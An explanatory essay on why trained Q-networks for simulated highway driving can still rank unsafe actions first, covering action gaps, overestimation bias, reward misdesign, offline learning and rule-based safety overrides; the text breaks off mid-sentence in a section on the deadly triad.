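# Why a trained Q-network can still choose unsafe actions, and what rule-based safety overrides miss

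## Q-networks, unsafe actions and safety overrides

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Some agents choose their actions with a Q-network, a neural network that takes in a description of the current situation and estimates the long-run reward that will follow each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Engineers have tried this method on tasks such as highway driving, where a bad choice can injure people. Because the estimates can be wrong, the action with the highest one may end in a crash. Engineers therefore often add a safety override, a module that checks the chosen action and replaces it if the check fails, but the override can also be wrong.

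### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward, a number the agent receives after every step. "Markov" refers to the assumption that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For a car on a highway, the state might list its own speed and the distance and speed of each nearby vehicle. The actions might be to brake, hold speed or change lane, and the reward might rise as the car nears its desired speed.

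The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps ahead has weight γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight, and one thirty steps away keeps about 4%.

The Q-value of an action in a state, written $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew these values exactly would have no need to plan. It could take the greedy action, the one with the highest Q-value in the current state, and do so at every step. Q-values at neighbouring moments hang together through the Bellman equation:

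$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next state, and the expectation averages over the possible next states. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. To calculate these values, one can start with arbitrary guesses, use them to compute the right-hand side of the equation, replace the old guesses with the results, and repeat. The guesses converge to the true values if there is a separate guess for every pair of state and action.

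A table can hold those guesses for a small problem, but it soon becomes too large. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019) describes the car and the traffic around it with 27 numbers and allows 12 actions. Even with each number cut into only ten levels, the table would need 12 × 10²⁷ entries. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) points out that separate estimates also allow no generalisation. What the agent learns with a lorry 40 metres ahead has no effect on the entry for 41 metres, so it would have to visit nearly every entry to learn them all.

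Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has far fewer adjustable parameters. When the formula is a neural network, Mnih and colleagues call it a Q-network. The highway network of Nageshrao and colleagues, with two hidden layers of 100 units, has roughly 14,000 parameters in place of the table's 12 × 10²⁷ entries. All states share these parameters, so an adjustment that corrects the score in one state shifts the scores in others. This is how the network can produce a sensible score for traffic that wasn't in its training data, but it also prevents anyone from setting its scores one by one.

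### Deep Q-learning

Mnih and colleagues gave their network one output per action, so that a single pass scores all the actions at once. Their training algorithm, deep Q-learning, repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts. With a small probability ε it picks an action at random; otherwise it picks the one that the network currently scores highest.
2. It stores the experience (state, action, reward, next state) in a memory.
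3. It draws a random batch of old experiences from that memory.
4. For each one it computes a target: the reward received plus γ times the network's highest score in the next state, or the reward alone if the episode ended there.
5. It adjusts the parameters a little, so that the score of the action taken moves towards the target.

Step 3 draws experiences at random because consecutive moments of a game or a drive are nearly identical, and because the network's current action choices affect which situations come next. Mixing old experiences with new ones reduces both effects. In step 4, part of the target is itself an estimate from a network, a practice known as bootstrapping, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a person or a measurement supplies a fixed answer.

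A later version of the algorithm steadies the targets with a second copy of the network, the target network, whose parameters θ⁻ stay frozen between periodic updates from the network in training (the online network, with parameters θ). The target is then

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) proposed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, changes only this line. The online network picks the next action and the target network supplies its value:

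$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\big)$$

Suppose that in the next state the online network scores braking at 4.0 and holding speed at 5.0, while the frozen copy scores them at 4.5 and 3.8. The older target uses the frozen copy's maximum, 4.5. Double DQN selects the action the online network scores highest, holding speed, and uses the frozen copy's score for it, 3.8. This reduces an upward bias in the estimates.

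The random actions of step 1 let the agent learn about actions it would never try if it always chose its current favourite. In the Atari experiments, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames of training. After training, engineers can switch off exploration and let the agent act greedily. A crash during training may be just an unlucky random draw, but if a greedy agent steers into a crash that another action would have avoided, the network has ranked a dangerous action above a safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) states that even an agent that makes the best decision its current knowledge allows is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions.

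### Unsafe actions and unrecoverable states

An unsafe action often comes well before the harm it causes. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, with no free lane beside it. Full braking slows the car by 4 metres per second every second, so it needs 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 120 metres from the lorry, it can stop with 7.5 metres to spare. If it holds its speed for one more second, it is 90 metres away and braking can no longer prevent a collision. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the lorry about four seconds later at about 13 metres per second.

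*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) defines unsafe states and actions in a way that fits this case. The engineer lists the states that count as harm, here the collision itself. A state is unrecoverable (the paper's term is "irrecoverable") if no harm has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to it, as with the car at 90 metres. Harmful and unrecoverable states are both unsafe, and an unsafe action is one that leads to an unsafe state. Holding speed at 120 metres is therefore an unsafe action, although nothing goes wrong during that second. The immediate reward may even favour it, since braking reduces speed. Only the Q-value can reflect the danger, and to do so it must account for a collision five steps ahead.

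The engineer can usually list the harmful states, but the unrecoverable ones are much harder to list because they depend on how the system moves. For a car, that means braking power, road surface and, in traffic, other people. Thomas and colleagues assume that each action has one definite outcome. Könighofer and colleagues also consider actions with more than one possible outcome. They take the worst case, calling a state "dangerous" if the surroundings could force harm whatever the agent did. By that definition, a gap that is ample behind a steady driver may be dangerous behind one who could brake hard at any moment.

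### Overrides, penalties and shields

An override sits between the network and the controls. Engineers also call it a safety filter, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) calls it run time assurance. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a monitor that checks the proposed action, an intervention scheme that decides what to do with the result, and a fallback policy that supplies an action when the proposed one fails. For the car above, the monitor might check whether the car could still stop in time after one more second of the proposed action. The intervention scheme lets the action through if so and replaces it if not, and the fallback policy is full braking. This override lets the car hold its speed at 160 metres but brakes at 120 metres.

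According to Wang and colleagues, this arrangement keeps the car safe if the system starts in a state from which the fallback policy can keep it safe indefinitely, the override rejects every action that fails the check, and the fallback action itself passes. A check that looked only for a collision within the next second would let the car hold its speed at 120 metres and again at 90, and by the time it rejected an action, braking could no longer prevent a collision. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds practical requirements, including up-to-date state estimates and a corrective action that the machine can carry out.

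A penalty in the reward is a different device. It acts during training, by making harm expensive, and leaves the choice of action to the network. Thomas and colleagues work out how large it must be. Let a harmful state cost *C* at every step for ever after, let ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and suppose that harm follows an unsafe action within *H* steps. After an unsafe action the agent can collect at most $r_{\max}$ for *H* steps before the cost sets in, whereas an agent that stays safe collects at least $r_{\min}$ at every step. The best case after an unsafe action is worse than the worst case after a safe one when

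$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between −1 and 0, γ = 0.9 and *H* = 10, any penalty *C* above about 2.9 makes the true Q-value of every safe action in a state higher than that of every unsafe one. But a Q-network only approximates these values, and its errors can still rank an unsafe action above a safe one. An override does not depend on that ranking, because it checks the action after the network has chosen it.

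A shield is a safety override that a computer derives from a model, whereas simpler overrides consist of rules that an engineer wrote by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield in advance from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the computation finds the states from which it is already too late to avoid the fall and forbids the actions that lead there. A shield can either replace a bad action after the agent has chosen it or give the agent a list of safe actions beforehand, from which an agent using a Q-network takes the one with the highest score. Könighofer and colleagues stress that the shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model, so it gives no protection against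 a danger the model leaves out.

### Two claims from highway driving

In 2019, Ford researchers wrote or co-wrote two papers that used Double DQN with hand-written rules on simulated highways. The papers describe the weaknesses of the network and of the rules.

Nageshrao and colleagues claim that function approximation leaves a small probability of an unsafe choice "even after convergence" and without exploration. For example, a trained network driving a car in the right-most lane, beside a concrete barrier, may on rare occasions choose to change lanes to the right. "Convergence" is weaker here than it is for a table, because it means only that the average reward has stopped improving, and a network can reach that point with many of its individual scores still wrong. Nageshrao and colleagues do not estimate the probability they call small. They report that their override kept intervening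 after training, and that further training on the rejected actions made the interventions rarer but never eliminated them. They suggest function approximation and "rigid and static safety rules" as possible reasons for the remaining interventions, but do not separate the two.

Safety rules protect against the network's unsafe choices only when they catch them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) claim that handcrafted rules may not be enough to prevent collisions, because the surrounding vehicles behave in such varied ways, and that the rules may also restrict the car's movements more than safety requires.

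## When an error in the Q-values changes the chosen action

A trained network's Q-values are inexact, but they don't necessarily lead to wrong choices, because the agent uses them only to rank its actions. Even large errors can leave the ranking unchanged if the true values are far enough apart.

### How large the error has to be

Take a state in which *b* is the best action and *u* is an unsafe one. Write $\hat Q$ for the network's estimates, and suppose that every estimate in this state lies within *e* of the true value. If the agent takes *u* all the same, the network must have scored it at least as high as *b*, so

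$$Q^*(s,u)+e\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,u)\;\ge\;\hat Q(s,b)\;\ge\;Q^*(s,b)-e$$

and therefore

$$Q^*(s,b)-Q^*(s,u)\;\le\;2e$$

The difference on the left is the action gap of *u*, which is how far its true Q-value falls below the best action's. The agent can choose an unsafe action only if its gap is at most 2*e*. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) proves this for states with two actions, and the same argument applies to any pair of actions in states with more.

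For instance, suppose braking is worth 10 and holding speed is worth 7, a gap of 3. If no estimate is off by more than 1, braking scores at least 9 and holding speed at most 8, so the agent brakes. If the estimates can be off by 2, braking may score 8 and holding speed 9, in which case the agent holds its speed.

An error above half the gap can cause a wrong choice, but doesn't always. For the network to choose the unsafe action, its error on that action minus its error on the best one has to reach the full gap, and the unsafe action must also outscore every other alternative. If the network scores all actions 30 too high, the ranking doesn't change. Farahmand uses this to explain why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from the truth.

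However, the gaps between actions' Q-values can be tiny compared with the Q-values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that, after training with Double DQN on Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the average gap between the best and second-best action was about 0.04, while the average value of a state was about 15. Errors of 0.02 in opposite directions, or 0.13% of a typical value, could therefore swap the two leading actions. A network can be accurate to within a fraction of a per cent and still rank its actions unreliably, although many such swaps would do no harm because two moves often serve equally well.

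One reason for small gaps is that a Q-value measures the return expected from taking an action for one step and acting well afterwards. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second, a mistake that the agent can still correct lowers the Q-value very little. For this reason, *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) suggests that wider gaps may be crucial for systems that make decisions at a fine time scale, such as robots.

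### Lost return and the probability of harm

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much return such mistakes can cost in total. Suppose that every estimate in every state lies within *e* of the truth. Let *L* be the most that the greedy agent loses in any state, compared with an agent that acts perfectly. In the state with the largest loss, the greedy action itself costs at most 2*e*. From the next state onwards the agent again loses at most *L*, discounted by one step. Hence *L* ≤ 2*e* + γ*L*, which gives

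$$L\;\le\;\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* give a similar short proof. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 20*e*. If the car decided ten times a second instead of once, and the discount per second stayed the same, γ would be about 0.9895 per decision and the bound would rise to about 191*e*.

Nobody can compute *e* in practice, because that would require the true Q-values. Singh and Yee instead use *d*, the largest amount by which one application of the Bellman equation would change any estimate. Since *e* is at most *d*/(1 − γ), the loss is at most 2*d*/(1 − γ)², or 200*d* with γ = 0.9. This bound is loose and still depends on the worst state.

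Even a tight bound on lost return would not bound the probability of harm, because return combines crashes and ordinary driving in one number. With a crash penalty of 100 and γ = 0.9, a loss of 0.5 could come from a 0.5% chance of an immediate crash, a 1.4% chance of a crash ten steps later, or a 97% chance of a crash fifty steps later. It could also come from driving a little too slowly without crashing. Singh and Yee warn that small losses need not mean "near success". In their example, a small enough discount factor makes reaching a goal worth hardly more than never reaching it.

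The rewards an agent collects before it comes to harm can also offset most of the penalty for that harm. In a two-state example by Bellemare and colleagues, an agent may eat cake or decline at every step. Declining earns nothing. Eating earns 1 but has a one-half probability of moving the agent permanently into a bad state, whose value is low enough to make eating once worse than declining by a small margin δ. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the value of the bad state is about −2.24. The network then ranks eating first if it overestimates the value of eating and underestimates the value of declining by just over 0.005 each. The greedy agent eats at every step until it enters the bad state, which happens within ten steps with probability 99.9%. An agent with exact values never enters the bad state, but its expected return is higher by only δ/(1 − γ/2), or about 0.018.

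### The barricaded lane

Nageshrao and colleagues' example of a lane closed by concrete blocks shows which kinds of harm a network misranks most easily. The discount factor here is 0.9, as in their experiments. The other numbers are illustrative: the reward is −100 for a crash, 1 for a lane change, and 0 for staying in lane. Nothing else distinguishes the two actions.

If the barrier is right beside the car, changing lane towards it brings a reward of 1 and an immediate penalty of 100. Its Q-value is −99 and its action gap is 99. The network would choose the lane change only if it overestimated it relative to staying in lane by at least 99, for example by scoring the lane change 49.5 too high and staying in lane 49.5 too low.

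Now suppose that the right-hand lane is open here but closed further on. Even with the best possible driving afterwards, the lane change carries a 5% chance of hitting the barrier ten steps later. The expected cost is 0.05 × 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.74, and the lane change still earns 1. The gap is about 0.74, so opposite errors of 0.37 suffice. In general, for a crash with probability *p* after *k* steps, a penalty *C* and an immediate benefit *g*, the gap is

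$$p\,C\,\gamma^{k}-g$$

| Crash after the lane change | True Q-value of the lane change | Action gap | Opposite errors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, immediate | −99 | 99 | 49.5 |
| Certain, ten steps later | −33.9 | 33.9 | 16.9 |
| 5% chance, immediate | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5% chance, ten steps later | −0.74 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 2% chance, ten steps later | +0.30 | the lane change is the best action | none |

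A crash lowers an action's Q-value less when it is delayed or unlikely, while the benefit of the lane change is immediate and counts in full. Actions whose harm is delayed and unlikely are therefore the easiest to misrank. A network whose Q-value errors never exceeded 1 could not steer into a barrier beside the car, but it could make the lane change with a 5% crash risk every time the chance arose.

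### Approximation error, reward error and exploration

At a 2% chance of a crash, the lane change has the highest correct Q-value, so a more accurate network would still choose it. Below the break-even point of about 2.9%, the fault is in the reward, whose crash penalty is too small for the risk that people would accept. The penalty threshold that Thomas and colleagues derived does not rule this out, because they assumed that each action has one definite outcome. Close to the break-even point, a fault in the reward is hard to distinguish from an error in the Q-values. At 3%, staying in lane has the highest correct Q-value, but errors of about 0.02 reverse the ranking.

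A larger penalty lowers the crash probability at which the gamble breaks even. With a penalty of 150, an agent with correct Q-values rejects the 2% gamble, but it would need a penalty of about 2,900 to reject a 0.1% chance of the same crash. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves, for the control problems it treats, that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest such penalty and defines a safe policy as one that minimises the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Its calculation relies on the smallest difference between any two policies in their probability of reaching a safe goal. This difference matters because, as in the barricaded lane, a smaller difference in risk requires a larger penalty to outweigh a fixed benefit.

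A huge penalty doesn't make the network's task easy either. If its errors grow in proportion to the values it has to fit, the size of the error relative to the penalty determines whether the chosen action changes. In the example with a 5% chance of the penalty ten steps ahead, when the penalty is 100, errors of 0.37% of the penalty in opposite directions on the two actions' Q-values are enough to change the choice. As the penalty grows, that figure rises towards 0.87% but never exceeds it.

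Published reward functions for driving have often penalized crashes far too little. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary trips under nine reward functions for which the total reward of each trip could be calculated. In one trip the car drives well and then crashes halfway, and in the other it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine functions gave the trip with the crash a higher total.

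They also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked under its own reward function. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 1 per kilometre and a crash subtracts 100. A completed trip is worth 10 and a crash halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, so 9.5 completed trips balance one crash. Including the 5 kilometres before the crash, that is 100 kilometres of driving per crash, so a car that crashes every 101 kilometres scores better than a parked one. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would still score better than a parked one. Their figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate and one of the nine functions comes from a racing game, but neither point does much to reduce a factor of 2,000.

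One practical reason to keep penalties lenient is that an agent that still drives badly may learn from a heavy penalty not to move at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. The proper value remains an open question. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that existing vehicle safety standards, such as ISO 26262, do not define safety in a way that engineers could use to set a reward. The choice of reward does affect how often cars crash. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compared versions of a driving reward in simulation, and at one traffic density a version with more safety-related terms lowered the collision rate from 42.5% to 35.5%. The added terms therefore solved only a small part of the problem.

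Exploration also produces unsafe actions, because it picks actions at random instead of by the network's ranking. In the training runs of Nageshrao and colleagues, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 20% over the first 7,000 episodes and stayed there for the last 3,000. Four of their twelve actions include a lane change to the right. If all twelve are equally likely to be picked at random, one decision in fifteen late in training is a random move to the right, or about 13 in a full episode of 200 decisions. A count of dangerous proposals from that period would therefore be little help in judging the network's scores.

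With random actions turned off, an engineer can compare returns to distinguish approximation error from reward error. Knox and colleagues describe such a test for reward functions. The engineer takes a recorded drive that contains the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour, and calculates the total reward of both versions. If the unwanted version has the higher total, the reward function favours the behaviour. If it has the lower total and the agent still behaves that way, the learning is at fault. One drive of each kind is not enough to test risky actions. In the example with a 5% chance of a crash ten steps later, the engineer would need about 400 simulated runs before the gap of 0.74 reached twice its statistical uncertainty.

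Researchers have often left out this comparison. Knox and colleagues looked at eight driving papers whose rewards also encouraged particular habits, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Only three reported the trained agents' return, and without it a reader cannot tell how many collisions came from imperfect learning and how many from the reward. Nageshrao and colleagues do not include the collision penalty in their list of parameters, so a reader cannot rule out a low penalty as a further reason why the override kept intervening after training.

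Bellemare and colleagues propose a way to widen action gaps, which would make a network's ranking of actions more robust. They change the Bellman equation so that an action that leaves the state unchanged is valued as if the agent would keep repeating it. In the cake example, eating is then valued as if the agent would keep eating until it reached the bad state, and with γ = 0.9 the gap grows by a factor of 1.8. The new equation lowers the values of inferior actions without changing which action is best. It can therefore protect against approximation error, but not against a reward weighted so badly that the risky lane change is the best action.

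### Small average errors

The 2*e* condition concerns the errors in one state, but deep Q-learning reduces a squared error averaged over many stored experiences. Suppose there are 10,000 states, and a network is exact in all but ten. In those ten, it scores the unsafe action 50 too high and the best action 50 too low, so its mean squared error is 10 × 50² / 10,000 = 2.5. A second network that is off by about 1.6 in every state has the same mean squared error, so an engineer can't use that average to tell them apart. The first network could steer into an adjacent barrier in its ten bad states, which the second could never do, although the second could take the 5% gamble in any state.

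Singh and Yee's bound avoids the problem by using the largest error in any state, but it can be very loose. For the network with ten bad states, *e* is 50 and the bound on lost return is 1,000, ten times the penalty for a crash. Farahmand also derives a bound from an average error, with each state weighted by how often an optimal agent visits it. That bound contains a factor for how much more often some other policy might visit a state than the optimal agent does. If another policy can reach states that the optimal agent never enters, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. States just before a crash are likely to be of this kind, because an optimal driver seldom or never enters them. Errors there barely affect the average, but an imperfect driver may enter those states and then depend on their Q-values.

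### What "a small probability" means

Once training stops, a Q-network is a fixed formula, so the same 27 inputs always give the same twelve scores and the same action. The "small probability" of an unsafe choice in the claim by Nageshrao and colleagues is therefore the probability that the car meets a traffic situation in which the network misranks the actions.

Those situations form regions because the network's scores change continuously with its inputs. If it ranks an unsafe action first by some margin at one combination of distances and speeds, it does the same at all combinations close enough to that one. Whenever the car enters the region, it makes the same mistake. Depending on its route, a car may never make a particular error or may make it every day, for example at a roadworks barrier on a commute. Near the edge of a region, sensor noise can cause the network to choose different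 actions for two readings of the same scene.

Any single figure for the probability therefore applies only to a particular mix of traffic, and how often unsafe choices occur also depends on the rate of decisions. If one decision in a million is unsafe, a car making ten decisions a second would make an unsafe choice every 100,000 seconds on average, or about every 28 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would make one every 100 seconds. At one decision a second, the rate in the Ford simulations, a single car would make one about every 278 hours.

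The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are spread. At ten decisions a second, one unsafe choice per million decisions means a dangerous moment every 28 hours on average if the mistakes are isolated, but a dangerous episode only every 556 hours if the car makes twenty wrong decisions in a row each time it enters a bad region. Clustering also weakens the evidence from test drives. If every decision were an independent draw, three million decisions without an unsafe choice, or about 83 hours of driving, would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million. But repeating the same quiet route for 83 hours mostly tests the same few regions.

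All this holds only while the network stays frozen. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changes during training on Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed it in about 10% of all states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change that many, the median answer was 1,000. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had levelled off. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same effect as unexpected changes in the network's outputs for states not in the training batch.

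Schaul and colleagues found that small action gaps contribute to these changes in the greedy action, since a training method that widens the gaps also made the changes rarer. They also found that agents often learned well with random actions switched off for nearly all of training, because the shifting greedy choices provided enough variety. An unsafe action during training may therefore come from a temporary ranking that the next update reverses, rather than from random exploration or a lasting error.

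A finished network's unsafe choices can depend on exactly when training stopped. One more update might leave the average reward unchanged but change which states lead to an unsafe action. Further training on rejected actions, as Nageshrao and colleagues did, might also change them. Interventions became less frequent, but this does not show that the remaining mistakes occurred in the same states as before. A test of the old network is therefore weak evidence about the retrained one.

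## Why a trained Q-network has errors where they matter

The way a Q-network learns tends to make its scores least reliable in the rare states where one wrong action leads to a crash. More training does not necessarily correct these errors.

### Missing data

Deep Q-learning can reliably correct an action's score only if the agent's memory contains examples of that action in similar states, and examples of dangerous actions are scarce. In the simulations of Nageshrao and colleagues, the agent trained for 10,000 episodes of at most 200 decisions each, so it had at most two million decisions to learn from. A situation that arises once in 100,000 decisions would occur about 20 times. Even if the agent chose half its actions at random throughout training, those random choices would include any given one of the twelve actions in that situation less than once on average.

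A Q-network scores even actions that its training data doesn't cover, using parameters fitted to other situations. If nearly all the lane changes in its replay memory were harmless, a lane change towards a barrier may get a high score too. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for unrealistic values given to state-action pairs missing from the data. Bootstrapping then spreads the error, because the training target for each action includes the highest score in the next state, even if that score belongs to an action the agent has never tried there.

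A few examples may not be enough either, because a small sample can misrepresent how often each outcome follows an action. For example, the lane change leads to a crash ten steps later in 5% of cases. If the memory holds 20 such lane changes, there is a 36% chance that none ended in a crash. In that case, even a table with a separate entry for every state would value the lane change at +1 instead of −0.74 and rank it above staying in lane. Fujimoto and colleagues describe a third source of error. Training weights each situation by how often it appears in the data, so a network that cannot fit everything will fit the common situations first.

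In one experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, one agent controlled the robot and stored its experiences, while a second agent learned from the same experiences with the same algorithm but never controlled the robot during training. The second agent performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's remained stable. In another test, an agent learned from a million steps recorded by a trained expert. It soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, because its value estimates for them were too high, and it failed to learn the task.

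The algorithm in these tests, DDPG, uses an additional network to choose among continuous actions, so the effect may differ in size for a Q-network with twelve actions. However, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar weakness on Atari games, where the actions are discrete. The existing algorithms did worse than the agent whose fixed set of experiences they learned from.

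An agent that collects its own data can correct some of these errors. If it overestimates an untried action, it will soon choose that action, observe the poor result and lower its estimate. When the action is dangerous, that result is a crash, which is acceptable only in a simulator. The agent also stops correcting errors when training ends.

One remedy is to keep the agent close to what its data cover. Fujimoto and colleagues train a separate model to propose actions similar to those in the data, and the Q-network chooses among the proposals. They prove that an agent under this kind of restriction does at least as well as the one that supplied the data, from any state in the data. The proof assumes that each action has one definite outcome and that there is a separate value for every state and action. A Q-network on a highway meets neither condition. Even so, a version for discrete actions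 outperformed all the earlier algorithms tested in the Atari benchmark.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave all actions available but lower the scores of those that the data do not support. They add a penalty to the training error. In one version, for each recorded state, it is

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)}-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\Big)$$

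where $a_{\text{data}}$ is the action in the record and α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term depends mostly on the highest scores, so training pushes those down. The second term pushes the recorded action's score up. Suppose there are only two actions, and the network scores braking, the recorded action, at 10 and an untried lane change at 11. The penalty pushes the lane change down and braking up with equal force, and the ranking soon reverses unless the ordinary training targets oppose it.

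Kumar and colleagues prove that, without the second term, a large enough α makes every score in the recorded states a lower bound on the true value, with high probability. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state. With the second term, the guarantee covers only the average score of the actions the agent takes, so the score of an action that is common in the data may still be too high. Even if every score were a lower bound, the agent could still choose the wrong action. If braking is worth 10 and scores 5, while holding speed is worth 7 and scores 6, the agent holds its speed even though both scores are below their true values.

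In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its performance on two simulated running tasks fell as the share of random behaviour in the data rose. This is plausible because the method favours actions that are common in its data, and it suggests that records from careful drivers would suit it better than records from exploring agents. However, careful drivers rarely get into dangerous situations, and Kumar and colleagues point out that a trained agent may reach states that its data do not contain. The method's penalty applies only in recorded states, so it gives no direct protection in the others.

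### Upward bias from taking the maximum

Even if a network's errors average out to zero, its training targets will tend to be too high. Each target contains the highest score in the next state, and an action is more likely to have the highest score if its error is positive. *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) identified this overestimation as a main cause of failure when researchers combined Q-learning with function approximation.

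Suppose that *m* actions are equally good and that their scores have independent errors, spread evenly between −*e* and *e*. On average, the *m* errors divide this interval, which is 2*e* wide, into *m* + 1 equal parts. The largest error therefore lies one part below the top, and the expected maximum is too high by

$$e-\frac{2e}{m+1}=\frac{m-1}{m+1}\,e$$

For two actions this is a third of *e*, and for the highway network's twelve actions it is 11/13 of *e*, or about 0.85*e*. With γ = 0.9, this twelve-action bias adds about 0.76*e* to the target. If every state were like this one, bootstrapping would compound the bias until all scores were about 7.6*e* too high.

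Errors that aren't random can also make the highest score too high. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that if all *m* actions in a state are equally good and their errors average zero with a mean square of *C*, the highest score is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever caused the errors. In an example without randomness, they fitted a polynomial for each of ten equally good actions to exact values at a handful of states, leaving out different states for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value at almost every state. A more flexible polynomial passed through all the given points but was less accurate between them, and the overestimation grew.

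The bias from taking the maximum can change the ranking of actions because it grows with the size of the errors, which are larger where data are scarce. Suppose that staying in lane leads to a familiar state, where scores are accurate to within 0.5, and changing lane leads to an unfamiliar one, where they can be off by 3. If all twelve actions in each of those next states are equally good, the bias adds about 0.38 to the target for staying in lane and about 2.28 to the target for changing lane. This favors the lane change by 1.9, more than twice the gap of 0.74 that would otherwise keep the agent from choosing the lane change with a 5% crash risk.

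Van Hasselt and colleagues found that deep Q-learning overestimated its returns in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the agent's scores fell as the overestimates grew. Double DQN made learning much more stable in those two games and raised the median score over all 49 from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Pong, however, the agent played optimally despite slight overestimation.

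Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and values it with an older copy. Some upward bias remains because the two networks share many errors. If their errors were independent, an action that the current network scored too high would be no more likely than any other to get too high a score from the copy, and the bias would disappear. Immediately after each copy is made, the two networks are identical, so the Double DQN target is the same as the ordinary one.

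In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained Double DQN on 57 Atari games and compared its Q-values with the returns the agents then achieved. The Q-values were still too high in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the Double DQN agent of van Hasselt and colleagues had earned no points. Nagarajan and colleagues then trained one network to produce two sets of Q-values, updating them from different batches of experience and using each set to value the actions the other rated highest. This reduced the overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the typical game score by 31%.

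Using two entirely separate networks reduced the bias further, but the estimates often fell below the true returns, and the improvement in score shrank to 23%. Giving each of these networks its own memory reduced the bias again, but performance dropped substantially, possibly because each network learned from fewer experiences and had to generalise more. The network with the least bias therefore does not necessarily make the best choices.

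Removing the bias from the targets also doesn't change how the finished agent chooses, because it still takes the action with the highest score. For the lane change with a 5% crash risk, suppose the scores of both actions have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1. Neither score is biased, but the lane change would still get the higher score in about 20% of such states.

### Instability from bootstrapping on other behaviour

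Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it estimates the value of one way of acting using data from another. The agent's memory holds random actions and choices by earlier versions of the network, while the targets are calculated as if the agent will take the highest-scoring action from the next state onwards. Researchers call the combination of off-policy learning, bootstrapping and function approximation the "deadly triad" because together they can make value estimates grow without limit.

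An example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, which van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, use as their starting point, shows how this can happen. There are two states, the first leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so both true values are zero. The approximation has a single parameter *w*. It gives the first state the value *w* and the second state 2*w*. If training updates only the first state, the target is γ × 2*w*, and with step size α each update changes *w* to

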